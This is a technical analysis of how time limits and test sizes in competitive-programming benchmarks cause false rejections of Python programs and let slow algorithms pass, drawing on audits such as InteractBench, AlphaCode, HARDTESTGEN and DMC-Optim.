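C++ should have a smaller lead over Python on a benchmark that relaxes Python's time limit. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) relaxed the limits for Python and Java in a side experiment that tested five model configurations in C++, Python, Java and Go. The problems were interactive, meaning that a program has to obtain hidden information by sending queries to the judge. The experiment also tried adding to the prompt a template for exchanging messages with the judge.

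| Model | C++ | Python | C++ with template | Python with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.2% | 55.0% | 55.7% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 30.9% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.8% | 6.0% | 14.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 5.8% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

GPT-5.2 does equally well in Python and C++. This is consistent with the idea that time limits cause the advantage C++ has elsewhere, but the experiment has no run with the original limits for comparison. Interactive problems may also depend less on speed, because many of them restrict the number of queries more tightly than the amount of computation.

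DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning scored less than half as high in Python as in C++, but the template alone removed most of the gap. Li and colleagues found that without the template, Python programs more often ended up idle, with each side waiting for the other to send something. Their judge measures processor time and gives blocked programs a separate verdict. If it had reported these failures as timeouts, as ICPC warns that its own judge does, they would have looked like evidence that Python was too slow.

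### What verdict counts add

Counting verdicts in both languages helps separate the two causes. Suppose a model writes 100 programs in each language and scores 50% in C++ and 40% in Python. The middle columns show possible Python verdicts under each explanation.

| Verdict | Python, if the limit causes the gap | Python, if fluency causes it | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong answer | 35 | 42 | 35 |
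| Time limit exceeded | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Run-time or compile error | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The comparison needs C++ results because correct algorithms can time out in C++ too. For *Idea First, Code Later*, an expert reviewed 22 model-written editorials and judged 15 algorithmically correct. Of the 15 C++ programs based on those editorials, 12 were accepted, two timed out and one had a run-time error.

Souza and colleagues come closest to providing such counts. On the 28 problems that Phi-4 solved only in C++, they list 12 timeouts, 18 wrong answers and 9 run-time errors among the Python submissions. These add up to only 39, but all 84 Python attempts on those problems must have failed. Each figure is therefore probably the number of problems on which that verdict occurred, with some problems counted under more than one verdict.

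On that reading, timeouts occurred on 12 of the 28 problems and can't explain Python's failure on the other 16. Even if all 12 were false rejections, correcting them would raise Phi-4's Python score only from 63.6% to 67.9%. Some of the run-time errors may also be due to the language and not the algorithm. For example, CPython by default stops a program at about 1,000 nested function calls, a limit that a recursive search on a large graph can easily exceed.

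Timeouts were much more common when a stronger model attempted harder problems. Souza and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the 38 problems that another OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, had failed to solve. o1 solved three. On the other 35, they list 30 timeouts, 14 wrong answers, 5 memory failures and one run-time error. The study's standard prompt asks for Python, so the time limit may have wrongly rejected many of the programs that timed out, but those programs could equally have been brute force. Souza and colleagues didn't run o1 on the same problems in C++, which would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

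Extra timeouts in one language may come from inefficient programs rather than from the language's speed. Ivanova and colleagues found noticeably more timeouts in Java, Rust and Go, and suspect that models sometimes write inefficient programs in them. Rust and Go are compiled languages, so their speed is an unlikely cause. A model might likewise choose a less efficient algorithm in Python than in C++.

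### Translating the program that timed out

A better test would keep the program and change only the language. A researcher would take a Python program that timed out, translate it line by line into C++ with the same algorithm and data structures, and run it on the same tests under the original limit. If the translation passes, the Python verdict was a false rejection by the problem setter's standard. If it times out again, the algorithm is too slow or the implementation is wasteful in any language. If it prints a wrong answer, the program has a different fault that the timeout hid. The model's fluency in C++ would not affect the result, because the model wouldn't have to solve the problem again.

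Souza and colleagues ran a very small version of this test. One of them, an experienced competitive programmer, reviewed 21 of the problems that Phi-4 had failed and found three where the algorithm seemed right but the program ran out of time. They asked Phi-4 to rewrite those three solutions in C++ without changing the logic, and two passed. The third, for problem 1541-B, still failed because the problem needed an algorithm with a lower time complexity, although the reviewer had classed the approach as conceptually correct.

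The review also describes a fourth program, for problem 161-D. Its logic was sound, but it needed faster Python, with lists instead of dictionaries and loops instead of recursion. Counting that one, about 3 of the 21 failures were false rejections. If the same rate held for all 102 problems that Phi-4 failed in Python, about 15 of those failures would be false rejections, equivalent to 5 percentage points on its score. Even if the 21 problems were selected at random, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 36%.

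The rewriting wasn't strictly line by line, since the prompt also asked for better efficiency. Phi-4 could have improved the algorithm as well as changing the language, and a pass in C++ would then be weaker evidence that the language made the difference. To rule this out, a researcher could count the main loop's steps in both versions and check that they match.

Python programs are hard to translate exactly into C++. Python integers can grow without limit, while ordinary C++ integers overflow, so a careless translation can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Python's built-in functions also need C++ equivalents with the same time complexity. If a program removes items from the front of a list, as AlphaCode's solution to Backspace does, the translation has to shift the remaining items too, because replacing the list with a queue would improve the algorithm's time complexity.

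Translating in the opposite direction, from C++ to Python, would measure f, the share of sound programs that the limit rejects. A researcher would translate C++ programs that passed the full contest tests and count how many time out in Python. This avoids having to decide which failed programs were sound, although a literal translation of C++ may run slower than Python written to use the language's built-ins. Rerunning the original Python program with more time is simpler than either kind of translation, but a researcher couldn't tell from the rerun alone whether the language or the algorithm made the program slow.

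## What audits find among timed-out and accepted programs

An audit rechecks a judge's verdicts by other means, such as a longer time limit, a human reviewer or the original contest's judge. It can find false rejections among rejected programs and slow positives among accepted ones. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) audited 2,187 rejected programs by rerunning them with 100 times as much time.

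### Rejected programs with 100 times the time

The programs were answers to LiveCodeBench problems, written by 18 versions of one 32-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues trained on tests of different sizes. The prompts asked for Python. Six versions answered after reasoning alone, six could run Python code first, and six worked in a terminal. The judge ran each problem's tests from smallest input to largest and stopped at the first failure, so a program that timed out had already passed every smaller test.

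This table adds up the results for each group of six. The last column gives the lowest and highest figures among the 18 versions.

| Result with 100 times the time | Reasoning only | With Python tools | With a terminal | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 37% | 23% | 28% | 16–40% |
| Still timed out | 48% | 57% | 55% | 42–68% |
| Ran out of memory | 7% | 10% | 8% | 5–14% |
| Wrong answer | 3% | 5% | 4% | 1–11% |
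| Other | 5% | 4% | 5% | 1–8% |
| Number of programs | 863 | 702 | 622 | |

Zheng and colleagues interpret a pass as confirming that the program is correct but its algorithm is slow, but a good algorithm could produce the same result because Python itself is slow. They don't state the original time limit, but one training prompt in the paper gives 2 seconds, and the rerun would then have allowed 200. If the largest test has 50,000 items, C++ runs a billion steps a second and Python is 50 times slower, a quadratic algorithm takes 125 seconds in Python. An adequate algorithm that takes 0.1 seconds in C++ takes 5 in Python. Both Python programs fail at 2 seconds and pass at 200, but only the second is falsely rejected.

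A hundredfold increase in the time limit lets many brute-force programs pass. A quadratic program can then handle inputs ten times as large, so with ordinary Python loops the largest manageable input rises from about 6,300 items to about 63,000.

Nearly all of the programs that still timed out must have had a slow algorithm, an infinite loop or some other fault. Rua and colleagues measured a slowdown factor of 51 between C++ and Python. At that factor, a Python program would take more than 200 seconds only if its C++ version took more than 3.9 seconds, and that version would itself fail a 2-second limit.

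One of the paper's examples is a program written by the model that would be too slow in any language. The task is to find the largest n-digit palindrome divisible by a given digit k, where n can be as large as 100,000. The program starts from a string of nines and works downward one palindrome at a time. For n = 100,000 and k = 2, the last digit has to be even, so the matching first digit can be at most 8. The program would have to try about 10^49,999 palindromes before reaching one that starts with 8. Another Python program, which tracks the possible remainders, solved the same case in 0.16 seconds.

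In the audit, 652 of the 2,187 programs passed every test when they had more time, so at most about 30% of these failures were false rejections of sound programs that needed only a longer limit. Some of the programs that ran out of memory might also have been adequate in C++, since Python's data takes up more memory. Counting all of those raises the upper bound to 38%.

The bound is much lower as a share of all the programs the models wrote. Across repeated training runs of the version that trained on the full tests and used no tools, 8.7% of programs for hard problems had resource failures and 49.0% had other incorrect results. About 35% of that version's timed-out programs passed the rerun. Even if all of those were false rejections, they would make up about 3% of its programs for these problems and 5% of its failures. Souza and colleagues' reviewer found about 3 false rejections among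 21 failures by Phi-4, or 14%, but that sample was far smaller and used Codeforces' own tests.

#### What the timeouts were hiding

With more time, 1% to 11% of the programs gave a wrong answer that the timeout had hidden. Zheng and colleagues then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify each program that still hadn't finished as either logically correct but naive or buggy. They took a majority vote over several replies and reviewed disagreements by hand. Across both stages, they reclassified 5% to 32% of the original resource failures as correctness failures, depending on the version.

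The question to Claude had no option for a program with an adequate algorithm that was too slow only because it was in Python. The reclassification has the same gap, since it can move a program from "too slow" to "wrong" but never to "should have passed". This suits the paper's aim of checking whether hidden bugs distorted a comparison between models, but it doesn't show whether programs timed out only because they were in Python.

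Data on how each program's running time grows from small tests to large ones would help answer the question, but the paper reports only the verdicts.

Some programs that exceed the original time limit would run out of memory and crash if only that limit were raised, so a timeout doesn't always mean that a program is correct but slow. Zheng and colleagues describe programs of this kind that build large lookup tables or store entire search trees.

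### Accepted programs that were wrong or too slow

The best-known estimate of slow positives comes from the AlphaCode paper of 2022. The researchers took 50 problems that one of their models had solved according to the tests, and manually examined one accepted program for each. They did this twice for contest data, once with the tests they had scraped and once with the released version of CodeContests, which has many more tests per problem.

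| Among 50 accepted programs | Scraped tests | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 31 (62%) | 2 (4%) |
| Right answers, but too slow | 13 (26%) | 21 (42%) |
| Right answers and fast enough | 6 (12%) | 27 (54%) |

The extra tests removed nearly all the wrong programs but left many slow ones. AlphaCode's developers made those tests by mutating existing inputs, such as by changing a number or swapping characters, which tends to produce inputs of about the same size. A small input made this way can expose a wrong answer without being large enough to make a quadratic program slow.

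The combined figure for CodeContests, 46%, includes the 4% of programs that were wrong, although later papers often quote it as the share of slow programs. With only 50 programs, the true share of slow ones could plausibly be from about 28% to 57%. The estimate also comes from a model that is weak by current standards and made as many as a million attempts per problem. A stronger model that usually picks the intended algorithm would produce fewer slow programs that pass the same tests.

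#### Replacement tests

Three projects in 2025 set out to replace such tests. *CodeContests+* covers about 12,000 problems, and *Klear-CodeTest*, by Fu, Yang and colleagues, covers about 28,000. Zheng and colleagues found that *CodeContests+* has fewer tests than the original CodeContests but a much wider range of input sizes. When its developers checked *CodeContests+* against 1.72 million labeled submissions, the clearest improvement was that it accepted more of the correct ones.

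The third project, *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), produced tests for 26,600 problems and measured how well they work. GPT-4o writes a few small inputs directly, each at most 300 characters long. It also writes short programs that generate random inputs up to the problem's full size. Finally, it describes some flawed solutions, such as brute force, and writes generators for inputs on which they would fail or time out. The pipeline runs human-written solutions to get the expected outputs and keeps a test only when two solutions agree.

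He and colleagues then compared verdicts from these tests with official ones. They got official verdicts for language models' programs on 1,253 problems by running AtCoder's official tests or submitting the programs to Codeforces. For programs by people, they used recorded verdicts on 800 Codeforces problems. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, so wrong programs that pass and slow positives both lower it. Recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. Each figure below is an average over four levels of difficulty. TACO is another large collection of contest problems with tests.

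| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: precision / recall | GPT-4o: precision / recall | People: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61% / 79% | 88% / 75% | 81% / 81% |
| CodeContests | 52% / 86% | 85% / 89% | 78% / 86% |
| HARDTESTGEN, small inputs only | 42% / 92% | 81% / 98% | 63% / 94% |
| HARDTESTGEN, with large random inputs | 65% / 92% | 91% / 97% | 77% / 93% |
| HARDTESTGEN, all inputs | 79% / 92% | 93% / 96% | 79% / 93% |

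Among programs written by the weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, barely half of those that CodeContests accepted were correct. On the hardest problems, 11% were correct, compared with 56% of those that HARDTESTGEN accepted. The same tests had much higher precision on GPT-4o's programs, mainly because more of those programs were correct to begin with. A dataset that works acceptably for a strong model can therefore reward mostly incorrect programs early in the training of a weak one.

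Adding the larger and more adversarial inputs raised precision for the 7-billion-parameter model by 37 points and lowered recall by less than one point. Slow algorithms probably account for a good part of the gain in precision, since 30% of the incorrect programs by the three language models in the study failed the official tests by exceeding the time limit. Some of the gain comes from integer overflow and similar bugs, which large inputs also expose.

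On these figures, larger tests seem to have almost no drawback, but that conclusion is safer for C++ than for Python. The model-written programs that the paper shows in this comparison are in C++, so the language is unlikely to cause false rejections. The human programs come from a collection of Python submissions to Codeforces, which gives Python no extra time. If Codeforces stopped a sound Python program for running too long, He and colleagues counted that program as incorrect. Tests that accepted it would then lose precision even though their verdict was better.

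Recall has a similar weakness, because the Python programs counted as correct had already met Codeforces' time limits on full-size tests and so were unlikely to time out on HARDTESTGEN's. The 93% recall shows that the new tests accept most Python programs that are fast enough for a C++ limit, but it doesn't measure how they treat logically correct programs that are too slow for one. Timeouts made up 15% of the incorrect human submissions, and an unknown share of those could be false rejections.

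Low recall can also have causes unrelated to time. TACO's tests rejected a correct program that divides one integer by another because it printed more decimal places than the reference solution. The problem allows a small error, but TACO compares the outputs as text. About a quarter of the problems in HARDTESTGEN's dataset need a special function to compare answers. TACO rejects a fifth of correct programs here for the 7-billion-parameter model, but an auditor would need to check the verdicts before blaming the time limit.

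### Why a time limit can't make up for small tests

The appendix to *HARDTESTGEN* gives an example from AtCoder. A cafeteria sells N main dishes and M side dishes, with N and M up to 100,000, and some pairs are not allowed. The task is to find the price of the most expensive allowed pair. An obvious Python program checks every pair. A better one sorts the side dishes by price and, for each main dish, tries them from the most expensive down until it reaches an allowed one.

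He and colleagues generated tests for this problem with AceCoder, an earlier method in which a language model writes each input together with its answer. None of the 16 tests had more than 5 main dishes or 5 side dishes. A variant of their own method, for problems without a human solution, produced a test with 100,000 of each.

| | Largest AceCoder test | Largest HARDTESTGEN test |
|---|---|---|
| Main dishes and side dishes | 5 and 5 | 100,000 and 100,000 |
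| Pairs the slow program checks | 25 | 10 billion |
| Time in Python, at 50 nanoseconds a pair | about 1 microsecond | about 500 seconds |

On the small test, starting Python takes thousands of times longer than checking the pairs, so no usable time limit could reject the slow program and still accept the better one. Even a 30-second limit would stop the slow program on the large test.

AceCoder's tests are small because a language model has to work out the answer to each input it writes, and it makes more mistakes on long inputs. The method then discards tests that a stronger model's solution fails, which removes many of the long ones. Across 165 AtCoder problems with 50 programs each, AceCoder's tests accepted 32.5% of the incorrect programs, while those from HARDTESTGEN's variant accepted 17.7%. The two sets of tests rejected similar shares of the correct programs, 2.6% and 2.2% respectively.

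HARDTESTGEN's variant does not need the correct answer to its largest test. It gets answers for small inputs from a brute-force program that would never finish on the largest one, so a program passes that test if it prints anything within the time limit. A limit too short for Python would reject a sound program, so the method depends heavily on choosing the limit well.

#### Large inputs that are still too easy

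A large input alone doesn't always expose a slow program. In another AtCoder problem, the input is a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights, and a player can keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the longest run of moves. A single pass over the row solves it, but a C++ program by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B starts from every square and counts the moves from there, which takes quadratic time in the worst case.

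On random heights, the program hardly ever reaches that worst case, because runs of falling heights are usually short. It makes about 1.7 comparisons per starting square on average, or 172,000 in total. If the heights fall along the whole row, it makes about 5 billion comparisons. The program passed HARDTESTGEN's large random tests and failed only on the falling sequence, which GPT-4o had designed to defeat this kind of brute force.

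The speed gap between a slow algorithm and the intended one therefore depends on the input's structure as well as its length. A developer who judges tests only by file size could conclude that a dataset is demanding when a slow program would finish it in milliseconds.

LiveCodeBench has a similar weakness on at least one of its hard problems. The input is a grid of up to 200,000 rows and 200,000 columns with horizontal bars that fall until something stops them, and the program has to print where each bar lands. In a case study separate from the audit, Zheng and colleagues describe an accepted Python program that moves the bars down one row at a time until nothing changes. If the top row of the largest grid held 200,000 bars, each one column wide, the program would make about 40 billion moves, which would take more than half an hour in Python even at 50 nanoseconds a move. The program passed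 all of LiveCodeBench's tests for the problem, so it is very likely a slow positive.

### How long contest tests take to run

The exact time limit has little effect on either error if the largest tests finish almost instantly. Chambon and colleagues measured how often this happens while building DMC-Optim, a cleaned version of CodeContests for training models to write faster programs. They needed tests on which a better program would run measurably faster, but the original tests averaged 0.088 seconds and rarely showed such a difference.

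Chambon and colleagues started with 12,275 problems and reran the human solutions to check which were correct. For each problem, a language model wrote 10 programs to generate inputs, and each program supplied 15 candidate tests. They kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on its output. They also dropped tests that caused too many timeouts or crashes, solutions whose results didn't match their labels, and problems with too few correct solutions. This left 2,723 problems, or 22%.

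The last filter kept only problems that could separate fast programs from slow ones. The running times of correct solutions had to vary by at least 30% relative to their typical value, using a measure that isn't sensitive to a few extreme times. The original tests met this standard on at most 3.8% of problems, and the new large tests met it on 48%. This left 1,302 problems usable for rewards based on speed, about one in nine of the original set.

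| Running time of tests | 95% take no more than | 99% take no more than |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests tests | 0.145 s | 0.463 s |
| New large tests in DMC-Optim | 1.296 s | 3.710 s |

The new tests take eight or nine times as long at the upper end, so an ordinary contest time limit matters again. Between 1% and 5% of their running times exceed 2 seconds. The held-out part of DMC-Optim has about 122 large tests per problem, and a program fails if it is too slow on any of them. A 2-second limit could therefore reject well over 5% of correct programs, unless the slow tests are concentrated in a few problems.

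Even these figures may understate the difficulty. The filter removed tests on which too many human solutions timed out, and those would have included some of the inputs most likely to make a slow language time out. Removing them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but a developer who wanted to measure false rejections would have to study them.

#### LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench's tests are also light. Chambon and colleagues ran model-written programs on 10,125 tests for 287 of its problems, about 35 per problem. A typical test has tens of characters, compared with about a thousand for DMC-Optim's large tests. About 69% of the roughly 298,000 runs took less than 0.1 seconds, or less than a twentieth of a 2-second limit.

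Changing the time limit within the range of 2 to 10 seconds altered few verdicts. Most runs finished well before 2 seconds, and most of the others were still running at 10. On these tests, a developer who raises the limit from 2 to 10 seconds to be fair to Python would accept few additional programs, whether sound or slow. This also supports the earlier reading of *Multi-LCB*, which has a 6-second limit, as mainly a test of fluency in each language.

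It also helps interpret the audit at 100 times the limit, which also used LiveCodeBench. If the original limit there was about 2 seconds, few of the programs that passed the rerun can have finished within 10 seconds, so most must have needed more than five times the limit. At a slowdown factor of 51, a sound Python program that takes more than 10 seconds has a C++ version that takes more than about 0.2 seconds. LiveCodeBench's tests are so light that an adequate algorithm should seldom take that long in C++. Most of the programs that passed therefore probably used slow algorithms, as Zheng and colleagues assumed, and the true share of false rejections was probably well below the 30% bound. This inference combines two studies of different programs and depends on a limit that the first one doesn't state.

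Light tests rarely cause timeouts, but they make speed hard to measure. Chambon and colleagues found a fixed shift of about 53 milliseconds between two states of their test-running service. That is at least half the running time for 76% of the LiveCodeBench runs, so it could easily change which of two programs appears faster. But it would hardly ever push a program that takes 0.1 seconds past a 2-second limit. Such noise therefore matters much more in a pipeline that rewards faster programs than in one that only enforces a limit.

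### What changes when the tests get larger

Small tests hide the mismatch between C++ and Python and also let slow algorithms pass. Larger tests expose both problems. The next table gives Python running times for a problem whose intended algorithm is O(n√n) and whose obvious brute force is O(n²). It assumes that C++ runs a billion steps a second, that Python takes 51 times as long for both algorithms, and that the time limit is 2 seconds.

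| Largest test | Intended algorithm | Brute force | Verdicts in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 0.002 s | 0.05 s | Both pass, one a slow positive |
| 5,000 items | 0.02 s | 1.3 s | Both pass, one a slow positive |
| 20,000 items | 0.14 s | 20 s | Both verdicts right |
| 200,000 items | 4.6 s | 2,040 s | Both fail, one a false rejection |

The 2-second limit gives the right verdicts in Python only when the largest test has between about 6,300 and 115,000 items. Brute force passes if the largest test is smaller than that, and the intended algorithm times out if it is larger. In C++ the intended algorithm takes 0.09 seconds on 200,000 items, so a problem setter who tests only in C++ would not notice that the same algorithm times out in Python.

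Quadrupling the limit to 8 seconds moves the range to between about 12,500 and 291,000 items. This corrects the verdicts on the largest tests in the table, but it also lets brute force pass on a dataset whose largest test has only 10,000 items. The multiplier needed for full-size tests can therefore make verdicts worse on a dataset with smaller tests, so a developer who switches from one dataset to the other has to choose a new Python limit.
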